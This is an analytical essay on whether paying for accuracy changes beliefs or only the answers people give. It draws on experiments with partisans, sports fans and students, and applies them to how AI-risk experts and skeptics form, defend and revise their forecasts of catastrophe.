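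But FRI's questions exaggerate the contrast. FRI asked participants how they would react if their own side moved away from them, and if the other side moved toward them. A skeptic who is already at 0.1% will not change their forecast much on learning that an opponent has moved closer to their view. FRI could have made the comparison fairer by also asking how participants would react if the other side became more extreme.

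An organizer could separate trust from conformity by telling participants that their peers had changed their minds, then collecting half of the new forecasts in public and half anonymously. Trust in the peers' information should affect both sets of forecasts equally, while the wish to fit in should affect the anonymous ones less. Either way, paying opponents to exchange arguments may be a weak way to change beliefs, because many of these participants expected to learn more from their own allies changing their minds.

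## Whether payment changes beliefs or only the answers people give

Suppose a skeptic gives a 20% chance, in an ordinary survey, that some AI model will pass a test of dangerous abilities next year, but says 40% in a survey that pays for accuracy. She may have believed 40% all along and said less out of loyalty to other skeptics, or the money may have persuaded her to spend a month reading, which changed her mind. The organizer sees the same two numbers either way. Under reciprocal scoring, she might still believe 20% and be reporting what she expects the other team to say.

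To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can ask her again a few months later, in private and without payment. If she had said 20% only to support her side, she has every reason to say it again, whereas a real change of mind should last. This test is imperfect because people forget what they learned and like to seem consistent. The experimenter can also record what she reads. If payment only stops her from answering to support her side, her answer should change within seconds and her reading habits should stay the same. A third test is whether she makes sacrifices that fit her new answer, such as giving up a research project that makes sense only at 20%.

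Giving paid participants on both sides the same new evidence also helps show why they disagree. If they were only giving answers that supported their side, most of the disagreement should have disappeared once they were paid for accuracy. If they disagree because they had read different things beforehand, they should still disagree but give the new evidence the same weight. Motivated reasoning would lead them to weigh it differently even when they were trying to get the answer right.

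Most experiments on payment assign it at random, which is a big advantage over the AI-risk studies, but few include these further checks.

### Paying Democrats and Republicans for facts

American voters tend to report a better economy when their own party holds the presidency. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether voters believe what they report. They asked two nationally representative samples about topics such as unemployment, the federal debt and the price of gas while George W. Bush was president. In the 2004 survey, which 618 people completed, a random group could earn $1 for each correct answer. In the 2008 survey, which 1,511 people completed, a third could earn $2 per correct answer. Another third got only a message that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could.

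Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's party, minus the percentage that were wrong in a way that embarrassed it. Across both surveys, payment cut this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. The 2008 survey shows how the two treatments compare:

| 2008 survey | Flattering errors | Correct | Embarrassing errors | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
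| Neither payment nor appeal | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

A one-sentence appeal without payment worked as well as the money. It made answers less partisan but hardly raised the share that were correct, because people made fewer mistakes in their party's favor but more against it. The estimates are also rough. The 5.4-point fall across both surveys has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as ten points.

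Payment could not have led people to study the subject, because they had only about a minute for each question. It could have made them search their memories more fairly, guess more carefully, or admit to something they already knew. Prior and colleagues give the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and guesses that it is high because a Republican is president. With money at stake, she might notice that this is a poor way to guess. They call these biases in answering motivated responding, as distinct from motivated processing, in which people dismiss unwelcome information when they first meet it. Expressive responding, in which people know the answer but give another, is one form of motivated responding.

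The people who knew most about politics were the most biased when nobody encouraged them to be accurate. With payment or the appeal, that pattern disappeared, while people who knew little showed no improvement. This would be expected if knowledgeable partisans had the right information but held it back. In a random half of the 2008 survey, the questions also mentioned President Bush by name, and payment and appeals helped about half as much, though that difference could easily be chance.

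*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found similar results in a 2008 election survey and among online workers in 2012. According to Prior and colleagues, payment closed slightly more than half of the gap between the parties. In the 2012 experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid people for admitting that they did not know, and the gap shrank further. Some of the disagreement that remains despite payment must therefore come from people who have no real belief and guess in their party's favor. If a paid survey makes everyone pick an answer, those guesses will be counted as real beliefs.

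*Do you really believe that?*, a 2024 paper, reports a similar contrast between attitudes and paid estimates. About 15% of Republicans strongly rejected the claim that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30% of Democrats strongly rejected any link between an area's racial makeup and its crime rate. No such extreme groups appeared when participants made paid estimates from real data on the same subjects. Payment may not explain the difference, because some people may take more extreme positions when responding to a slogan than when estimating a number.

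### Football fans who stayed hopeful at $50

Wishful thinking about future events, such as who will win next Sunday, seems much harder to remove with money than voters' errors about the economy, because voters can often remember or work out economic facts.

Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of one game. About half got a game involving their favorite team, and the rest got a game between two other teams. The researchers randomly offered each fan either $5 or $50 in gift certificates for a correct prediction. If a fan privately gives her team a 40% chance, the other team is 20 percentage points more likely to win, so picking her own team lowers her expected winnings by $1 at the $5 stake and by $10 at the $50 stake.

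Fans picked their own team 81.0% of the time when offered $5 and 75.7% of the time when offered $50, a difference that chance could explain. Some of those picks were good ones, since just over half the fans supported the team that bookmakers favored, so Simmons and Massey compared them with neutral fans. The odds of predicting a win for the favored team were 4.5 times as high among its supporters as among neutral fans, and about a fifth as high among its opponent's supporters as among neutral fans.

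Picks alone could hide an effect of payment, because a fan could go from near certainty to a narrow preference and still pick the same team. But the fans also gave probabilities, and these barely differed between the two stakes. Supporters of weaker teams gave whichever team they picked an average chance of 70% when $5 was at stake and 69% when $50 was.

Even $50 may be too little to make a fan predict that her team will lose. Simmons and Massey therefore picked out 313 "true believers", who gave their predicted winner more than a 50% chance, expected to be more surprised if it lost than if it won, rated themselves extremely motivated to be accurate, and said they genuinely believed their prediction. These people were still clearly biased toward their own teams, though somewhat less than the whole group. This is good evidence that many fans sincerely believe their optimistic forecasts, but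 it isn't conclusive, because the follow-up questions carried no reward for honesty and a loyal fan could have answered those out of loyalty too.

Regular feedback doesn't seem to remove the optimism either. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected fans' predictions every week of the 2008 football season and rewarded accuracy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Irrational Optimism*, the fans were as biased toward their own teams after four months as after four weeks, even though their predictions became more accurate overall. Organizers of forecasting tournaments might therefore mistake rising accuracy for a sign that people are becoming less attached to their own side. Participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk also had about four months, but they didn't get weekly results on the questions that divided them.

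Professional knowledge may not reduce optimism bias much. *Optimism bias in fans and sports reporters* (2015) finds that ESPN reporters assigned to cover a team overestimated how many games it would win, as fans did.

### A month's income for the right answer

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the sums were trivial. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this objection in *Cognitive Biases*. They gave reasoning problems to 1,236 college students in Nairobi and randomly offered them a bonus of up to either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the typical student in the study received in a month. Each student first did one set of problems without payment.

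One problem gives the following facts. Of women screened for breast cancer at age 40, 1% have it. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without. A woman who tests positive then has cancer with probability

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

People usually give a far higher number because they don't sufficiently consider how rare the disease is. A student had to come within two percentage points of the right answer to earn the bonus.

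Students spent about 40% longer on the problems for the large bonus than for the small one, but did no better on most of them. Across the six kinds of task, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% even with a month's income at stake. Only one task, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, showed a statistically clear improvement, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Students in that task may have needed only to stop and check their first thought. In the others, they apparently didn't know how to find the answer, so spending longer on the wrong method didn't help. They seem to have been partly aware of this, since their confidence was almost the same at every level of pay.

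Enke and colleagues also asked 68 experimental economists and students trained in the field to predict the results. On average, they overestimated the effect of incentives, expecting performance to improve by 25% with small payments instead of none, and by another 25% with large payments instead of small ones.

Payment in Nairobi thus made people try harder, but rarely led to better answers. The football fans' failure was different, because they may have had all the knowledge they needed. The voters, by contrast, gave less partisan answers when paid a dollar or two. Payment had different effects across these experiments because people were getting things wrong for different reasons.

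### How far people move without a bonus

Payment would have more resistance to overcome if people normally refused to change their minds about politics. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, studied whether conservatives, or extremists on both sides, are especially rigid. The researchers disagreed about the answer. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

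In two studies, a total of 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, saw evidence for each statement, and rated it again. One statement was that state economies do better under Republican governors, and its counterpart was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents. In the first study, the evidence was little more than a sentence attributing the finding to research at a named university. In the second, it took the form of a blog post.

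Depending on the statement, between 54% and 68% of people moved toward the evidence, and between 11% and 25% moved away. The average conservative moved by 18 points in the first study and 13 in the second, and the average liberal moved by 20 and 15. People with more extreme views moved slightly less, by at most 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity. The extremity of someone's view is therefore almost no help in predicting how they will respond to evidence of this kind.

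The result is evidence against the idea that political opponents do not respond to facts, but it does not separate persuasion from a wish to please the researchers. All the evidence supported the statements, so both would have moved answers in the same direction. It is also unclear whether a 20-point shift was justified. A person who changes her mind that much because of one sentence about a university probably had no firm opinion to start with or trusts universities a great deal. Bowes and colleagues did not test payment, and their studies do not show whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

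### Whether forecasting softens people's politics

*Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) describes an experiment in which Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes tested their idea that forecasting makes people more moderate. They recruited volunteers for a tournament lasting several months and randomly assigned some to a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce, in his first 100 days, that the US was leaving a Pacific trade agreement. By the end, the forecasters had more moderate opinions on a range of policies and were less inclined to think the other side was full of extremists.

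This comes closer to measuring a change of mind than a paid quiz does. A question about policy opinions has no correct answer for an organizer to reward, so the forecasters had no financial reason to sound moderate. The control group also matters, because people with extreme opinions tend to drift toward the middle anyway. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* reports this for the US and the Netherlands. Without a control group, researchers would probably mistake some of that drift for an effect of the tournament.

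The forecasting company Good Judgment describes the study slightly differently, as a two-year tournament that compared people who "actively engaged" in forecasting with people who did not forecast. If the researchers left out the forecasters who lost interest but kept everyone in the control group, the comparison would no longer be fully random. Suppose both groups start with an average polarization score of 50, and 40% of the forecasters quit. If those who quit are more partisan, with an average score of 59, the remaining 60% average 44. Forecasting would then appear to have cut polarization by six points, although nobody had changed their mind.

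Even if the effect is real, payment may have contributed little to it. The control group didn't forecast at all, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rewarding accuracy from the effect of months of forecasting. Harford's explanations don't depend on money. He points to research in which people became humbler and more moderate after trying to explain how a policy works, and he notes that forecasters have to imagine how an unexpected outcome could happen.

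Harford also observes that the moderate position is not always correct. Moderating an extreme estimate of AI risk would make it more accurate if it was too extreme, but less accurate if it was already right.

### Betting on the climate

Money was more central to the two field studies in *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming* (Cerf, Matz and MacIver, 2023), where people bet on climate events. Afterwards they were more concerned about climate change, supported more action against it and knew more about it. As with the tournament, the change extended to attitudes that no one could pay them for.

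Cerf and colleagues suggest that both sides of a dispute can accept a market as an arbiter. They also argue that its anonymity protects people whose friends would disapprove if they sided with climate scientists. Payment could plausibly change beliefs in this way, especially in a dispute where people face disapproval for changing their minds.

Cerf and colleagues found that the effects depended on how well people's bets turned out in the first study but not in the second. If people were learning from the results, their success should matter. If it doesn't, the effects may have come from paying attention to the climate for a while, which a free newsletter might also make people do. People who have spent weeks on a climate experiment may also guess that the researchers hope to find them more worried.

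Scimex, a science news service, reports in its summary *Aussies love a flutter, so is betting on climate change a way* that the effects were small and did not depend on people's earlier beliefs or political ideology. The market appears to have affected people across the spectrum, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to raise concern in general, but equal shifts on both sides do not narrow the gap between them.

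### Why a refused bet says little about belief

Economists sometimes treat bets as the best evidence of what a person believes, since a wrong bet loses money. This works badly when betting on one side feels disloyal. The Journalist's Resource reports that most Americans would turn down a free bet that pays out if their own team loses. It gives the example of the Boston Red Sox, whose fans would risk nothing by taking the bet and would have some consolation after a defeat.

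Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, studied this reluctance among supporters of presidential candidates and of teams in several sports. They found that people refused to bet against their side because doing so would have implied something unwelcome about themselves, and that neither optimism nor a general dislike of hedging explained the refusals. According to the abstract, people declined when this "negative self-signal" outweighed the money.

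A little algebra shows how misleading a refusal can be. Let L be the fan's probability that the team will lose, W the payout on a free bet against it, and s the amount of money that would just make up for feeling disloyal. The fan accepts if

L × W > s

so a refusal shows only that L is at most s / W. If the payout is $10 and the feeling of disloyalty costs her $5, she might refuse even though she thinks her team has a 50% chance of losing. An economist who ignored s would conclude that she considered defeat impossible. With a payout of $100, the same refusal would mean that she put the chance of defeat at 5% or less. Larger stakes therefore make a refusal more informative, unless winning $100 from her team's defeat also feels ten times worse than winning $10.

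Loyalty also distorts bets in favor of one's own side. Suppose a contract costs $30 and pays $100 if AI causes some disaster by 2030. A person who gives the disaster a 25% chance expects to lose $5 by buying it, but she may still buy if showing that she stands by her warnings is worth more than $5 to her. A skeptic who privately gives it a 40% chance expects to gain $10, but he may pass because he would feel foolish holding it. Anyone who inferred their beliefs from these trades would overestimate her probability and underestimate his, and both errors would make the two sides look more divided.

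An anonymous market, of the kind Cerf and colleagues recommend, hides a disloyal bet from the bettor's friends and coworkers, but the bettor still knows about it. A forecasting tournament may have a slight advantage because a concerned expert can lower her probability from 30% to 25% without joining the other side, whereas a bet usually forces her to choose a side.

### From voters, fans and students to AI experts

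No study of AI risk has randomly assigned payment for accuracy, so predictions about how it would affect AI experts have to rely on studies of other people. The results for voters probably carry over best to questions about the recent past, such as how well a model performed on some test or how serious an incident was. Experts have this information, and it was knowledgeable voters whose answers became less partisan when accuracy mattered. If AI experts shade such answers to suit their side, a modest payment, or even a polite request for accuracy, might remove much of the bias. Leaving the names of the rival camps out of the questions would also be sensible.

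A voter who stops cheering for her party can report the unemployment rate she remembers, but experts making forecasts for 2100 have no such fact to recall. A skeptic who stops cheering for her side can only report her best judgment, and payment won't change that judgment if it is sincere. The football experiments suggest that biased judgments about the future often are sincere.

The comparison with football fans is imperfect because fans predict the win they want, while worried AI researchers predict an outcome they would hate. If people believe what they hope will happen, both the concerned and the skeptical should underestimate the danger. If they believe what would prove their own side right, the concerned should overestimate it and the skeptics should underestimate it. Evidence from football fans cannot separate these two motives, because a win satisfies both. The work on refused bets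 separates them better, because loyalty mattered even after the researchers accounted for optimism. It suggests that an expert's public identity could affect what she is willing to bet on, whatever she hopes will happen.

The Nairobi results apply only partly to AI experts, who are better trained than most college students. Many of them would solve the breast cancer problem easily. But unlike that problem, which has a correct answer and an accepted way to find it, estimating the probability of extinction from AI has no accepted method. If an organizer offered every expert a month's salary for a good forecast, they would probably work many more hours, which would have helped in 2022, when participants were tired. It is much less clear that the extra hours would lead the two sides to the same number.

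Most of the people in these experiments had also put little time into the questions. They spent a minute on the federal debt or read one blog post about governors. AI experts have often spent years on the arguments, so even a perfectly open-minded expert should change their beliefs less than a voter reading about a subject for the first time. If an experiment found only small changes among experts, that would not show they were more stubborn than the public.

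The tournament that appeared to moderate people's political views is the closest match in length and effort. But its questions were about events such as a president's first 100 days, and forecasters soon learned if they were wrong.

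## Community, career and worldview behind AI experts' estimates

Someone who has spent ten years on one side of the AI debate will usually have colleagues, a job and perhaps company shares that fit her estimate of the risk. Her view is identity-linked if it marks her as a member of a group and she would lose some of these things by changing it. Several studies find that AI professionals' views on risk correlate with their jobs and their reading. But people also choose jobs and reading because of what they believe, so the correlation alone can't show that anyone is protecting an identity.

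### Tool or agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw future AI as an agent that people may be unable to control. These are average ratings by occupation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

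| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Career interest would explain why safety researchers are the most worried, but not why academics are nearly as relaxed as people in industry, or why people in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. The sample is also very small. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship where Field did the study. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

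Field puts more weight on knowledge than on occupation. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but worried people also have more reason to read it. Knowing the vocabulary is also partly a sign of belonging to the AI safety community. A researcher who knows what "coherent extrapolated volition" means (roughly, what humanity would want if it were wiser) has almost certainly spent time reading that community's work. The link is weak in any case. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the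 risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

The survey also included a small experiment in which Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings, three about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Field found no clear difference between the groups in how their views changed, and suggests that people may have been defensive. But only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

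### What opposing experts argue about

If the two sides wanted different things, no forecast could settle their dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such differences in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break guests' arguments into premises, then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

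They then looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled the others. About 40% concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11% values. Facts had made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%. One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk near zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

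The 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned participants also traced their disagreement to forecasts and causes, so a clash of values probably isn't the main problem. Identity could still be involved, because disputes tied to identity are often about causes too. For example, Americans who disagree about gun laws argue over whether they reduce crime. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, but they warn that disputes now based on forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity.

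### An audience that had heard it before

In March 2026 about 180 people attended a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him for about 35. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report anonymous polls from before and after the event, in which they could match the two sets of answers for 89 people. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

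| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew the most changed their views the least. They were not necessarily closed-minded, since Soares was summarizing a book that some of them had probably read.

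There was no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The poll asked about familiarity only after the event, when people may have judged theirs by how much of the talk was new to them. Those who heard nothing new would then have called themselves experts and reasonably kept their estimates. The answer choices were ranges up to 20 points wide, so someone who moved from 42% to 58% would have shown no change. There were also only ten experts. If each had the same 22% chance of raising their estimate as people in the next most familiar group, the chance that none would do so is 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%.

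Before the talk, the familiar and unfamiliar attendees gave similar estimates, unlike the experts in Field's survey. That may be because they had all chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate was already in the 40–60% range before it began.

### Prizes, salaries and shares

Some AI researchers have far more money at stake in the industry than the 2022 tournament's top payment of $10,000. According to Mint's *Anthropic researcher quits over industry’s rush to build self-improving AI*, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public. At that valuation, an employee who owned one-millionth of the company would have $2 million in shares, and would lose $20,000, twice the tournament's top payment, if the share price fell 1%.

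Equity gives AI company employees a reason to be careful in public, but not a reason to believe that AI is safe. Their answers to an anonymous survey won't affect the share price. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks (Fortune, 2026). Public statements by current employees may therefore be a poor guide to what they think.

The pressure on belief itself may be more personal. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, says he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) calls this motivated reasoning and says he couldn't keep it up after ChatGPT was released. People who have changed their minds tend to judge their old views harshly, so his account may be unfair to his thinking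 in 2015. But the admission is embarrassing, which makes it somewhat more credible, and his case suggests that surprising evidence can change an expert's mind despite a career invested in the field.

Some people who build AI, or used to, give high estimates of its risk, which suggests that building AI doesn't reliably make people complacent. *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because these people chose to speak up, their estimates are weak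 evidence of what the average employee believes.

It isn't clear whether a high or a low estimate of AI risk would benefit a shareholder in an AI lab. Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) say that the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that protects them from competitors. If self-interest could lead the same employee to give either a high or a low estimate, it is a weak explanation for the one they give.

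People who work on the risks also have interests. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit for building safer AI, had raised $30 million from donors by June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and Bengio writes that Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million. An employee there who concluded that the danger was small would weaken the case for her own job. Bengio's letter is partly a recruiting appeal. But money can't be what first worried everyone in the field. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, points out that Hubinger was working on these problems long before language models were profitable.

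A researcher's standing among colleagues is harder to value in money. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the AI safety community is close-knit, has its own jargon, and relies heavily on trust and reputation. A researcher who publicly gave up the community's main concern could lose collaborators as well as income, and no tournament has offered enough to make up for that.

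### Who leaves and who stays

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. He had worked there for four months and was two months short of receiving any equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. That attention was a kind of reward, but he could not have counted on it, since Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February got roughly one million views in two days, according to Fortune.

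Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR shortly before Coxon left. Bengio then asked other safety-minded staff at the leading companies to leave too. If they do, the companies' remaining staff will be less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that half of a lab's 100 researchers put the risk at 5% and the other half put it at 25%, for an average of 15%. If 20 of the worried half leave for a nonprofit, the lab's average falls to (50 × 5% + 30 × 25%) / 80, or 12.5%, while the nonprofit's new arrivals average 25%. Someone reading a survey of both groups could mistake this difference for evidence that employers shape their staff's estimates.

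Coxon's description of his two former employers fits this. He says many people at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but believe nobody else would act responsibly. The two companies offer similar work and financial temptations, so if he is right, the difference probably comes from who joins and what their colleagues talk about. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* notes that former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, citing concerns about governance.

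The sorting is far from complete. Benton says that many of his former colleagues are terrified but stay because they expect less conscientious people to replace them. Two researchers who both put the risk at 15% could therefore respond to Bengio's appeal in opposite ways. People also leave for reasons other than extinction risk, as Zoë Hitzig did when she left OpenAI in February over its advertising plans.

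Academic researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety, which includes future catastrophes, and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Specialists in any subject mostly write with each other, and the study did not ask anyone about risk. But the separation means that safety researchers can usually finish a paper without having to persuade an ethics researcher.

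### How one warning can divide two honest readers

Suppose an AI lab warns that its technology could kill everyone. One reader, who trusts the lab, put the risk at 10% before the warning. She thinks the lab would be 60% likely to issue such a warning if the danger were real and 20% likely if it were not. The warning therefore triples her odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, and raises her estimate to 25%.

Another reader puts the risk at 1% and suspects the warning is marketing. He thinks a lab facing real danger might keep quiet to avoid regulation, so he gives the warning a 40% chance if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it is not. The warning therefore multiplies his odds by 0.8, from 1:99 to 0.8:99, and his estimate falls to 0.8%.

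The gap between their forecasts has grown from 9 percentage points to about 24, and her odds, which were 11 times his, are now about 41 times his. Both readers followed Bayes' rule exactly, but someone who saw only their forecasts would probably call the change hardening.

Their different levels of trust still need explaining, and the details of each warning matter. Marketing is a plausible motive for a company's press release but a poor explanation for Coxon's resignation, since he gave up his unvested shares. A skeptic who dismisses both as hype is not applying his own reason consistently. He could fairly reply that Coxon is sincere but mistaken. The resignation should then change his view a little, though much less than it changes the view of someone who thinks lab researchers are good judges of the danger.

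### Identity-protective cognition and its critics

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people often judge evidence by whether accepting it would set them against their own group. He calls this identity-protective cognition. Reasoning this way can make sense for the individual, because one person's opinion about climate change doesn't affect the climate but may lose that person friends.

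In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) asked about 1,100 Americans to interpret a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users did worse than the others, because only 75% of them improved, compared with 84% of non-users, even though more users improved in total. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see this. When the same numbers described a ban on carrying concealed handguns, people who were good with numbers did best when the right answer suited their politics, and they were more divided along party lines than people who were bad with numbers. If AI experts behave the same way, they will use some of their skill to defend the estimates they already have.

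Tappin, Pennycook and Rand object that experiments like this don't isolate the effect of loyalty. Researchers randomly assign the table but not people's politics, and liberals and conservatives also start with different beliefs about guns. Someone with good reason to think a law works should be suspicious of a table in which it fails. Druckman and McGrath make a related point about climate change, arguing that people who want the right answer may still reject a study because they don't trust its source. From the outside, this looks the same as rejecting an unwelcome conclusion.

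A variation on the lab's warning shows how strong this effect can be. Two readers both think there is a 50% chance that the lab is honest. An honest lab would warn with probability 90% if the danger were real and 5% if it were not, and a dishonest lab would warn with probability 80% either way. The warning then doubles both readers' odds of danger:

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.85 / 0.425 = 2

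A reader who began at 1% moves to 2%, and one who began at 50% moves to 67%. But the skeptical reader's trust in the lab drops from 50% to 7%, while the worried reader's drops only to 37%. The skeptic thinks an honest lab would rarely have reason to give such a warning, so he concludes that this one is probably dishonest. A psychologist who asked both readers to rate the lab would find the skeptic giving a low rating to a source that had contradicted him, even though loyalty played no part in his judgment.

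### Telling loyalty from different starting points

Researchers would need to measure people's starting beliefs, and their trust in the source, before showing them any evidence. They could then look for results that the two explanations do not share:

| What researchers could observe | If people are protecting an identity | If they only have different priors |
|---|---|---|
| People from rival communities, with the same starting estimate and the same trust in the source, judge one study | They judge it differently | They judge it alike |
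| People write down how far each possible result should move them, then see the result | They fall short mainly when the result hurts their side | They move about as far as they said, whichever side it helps |
| A random half of a group answers in front of colleagues and the rest answer anonymously | Public answers are closer to the group's usual view | The answers are the same |
| A researcher moves to an employer with a different outlook | Her estimate shifts after the move, toward her new colleagues' view | Her estimate changed before the move, or does not change |

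None of the above studies of AI professionals made these comparisons. Field measured occupation and vocabulary, and Kestin and Soares did not ask which community anyone belonged to. The forecasts from the 2023 collaboration could provide the second comparison as the outcomes become known.

Comparing experts across employers is complicated because a new job brings new information as well as new colleagues. Researchers who become more worried after joining a lab may have seen something worrying in its unreleased models. One check is to compare them with new finance or legal staff at the same company, who have the same colleagues and the same kind of shares but much less contact with those models. If the staff's estimates shift as much as the researchers' do, access to the models is probably not the reason.

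## What forecasters did when AI results came in

Some of the AI questions that people answered in 2022 and 2025 now have outcomes. These show which group was more surprised, and in a few cases researchers or rivals can also see what the same people said afterward.

### The first 38 answers

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI reports on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had outcomes by 2025. Four of the results came from well-known tests of AI. This is the probability that each group had given to what then happened:

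| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. Each of the four results favors the experts' view of AI progress by odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but the same improvement in language models was behind all four, so the combined odds are probably much closer to those from a single result.

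The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

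Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance, while a sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either. The typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events, which did not happen, and such a rule will also score well on extinction in every year that humanity survives.

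### Why the scores leave the dispute open

Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of extinction risk. One reason could be that the accuracy score combines questions about AI with ones about hydrogen, bioweapons and nuclear arsenals, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices has little to do with judging whether AI is dangerous.

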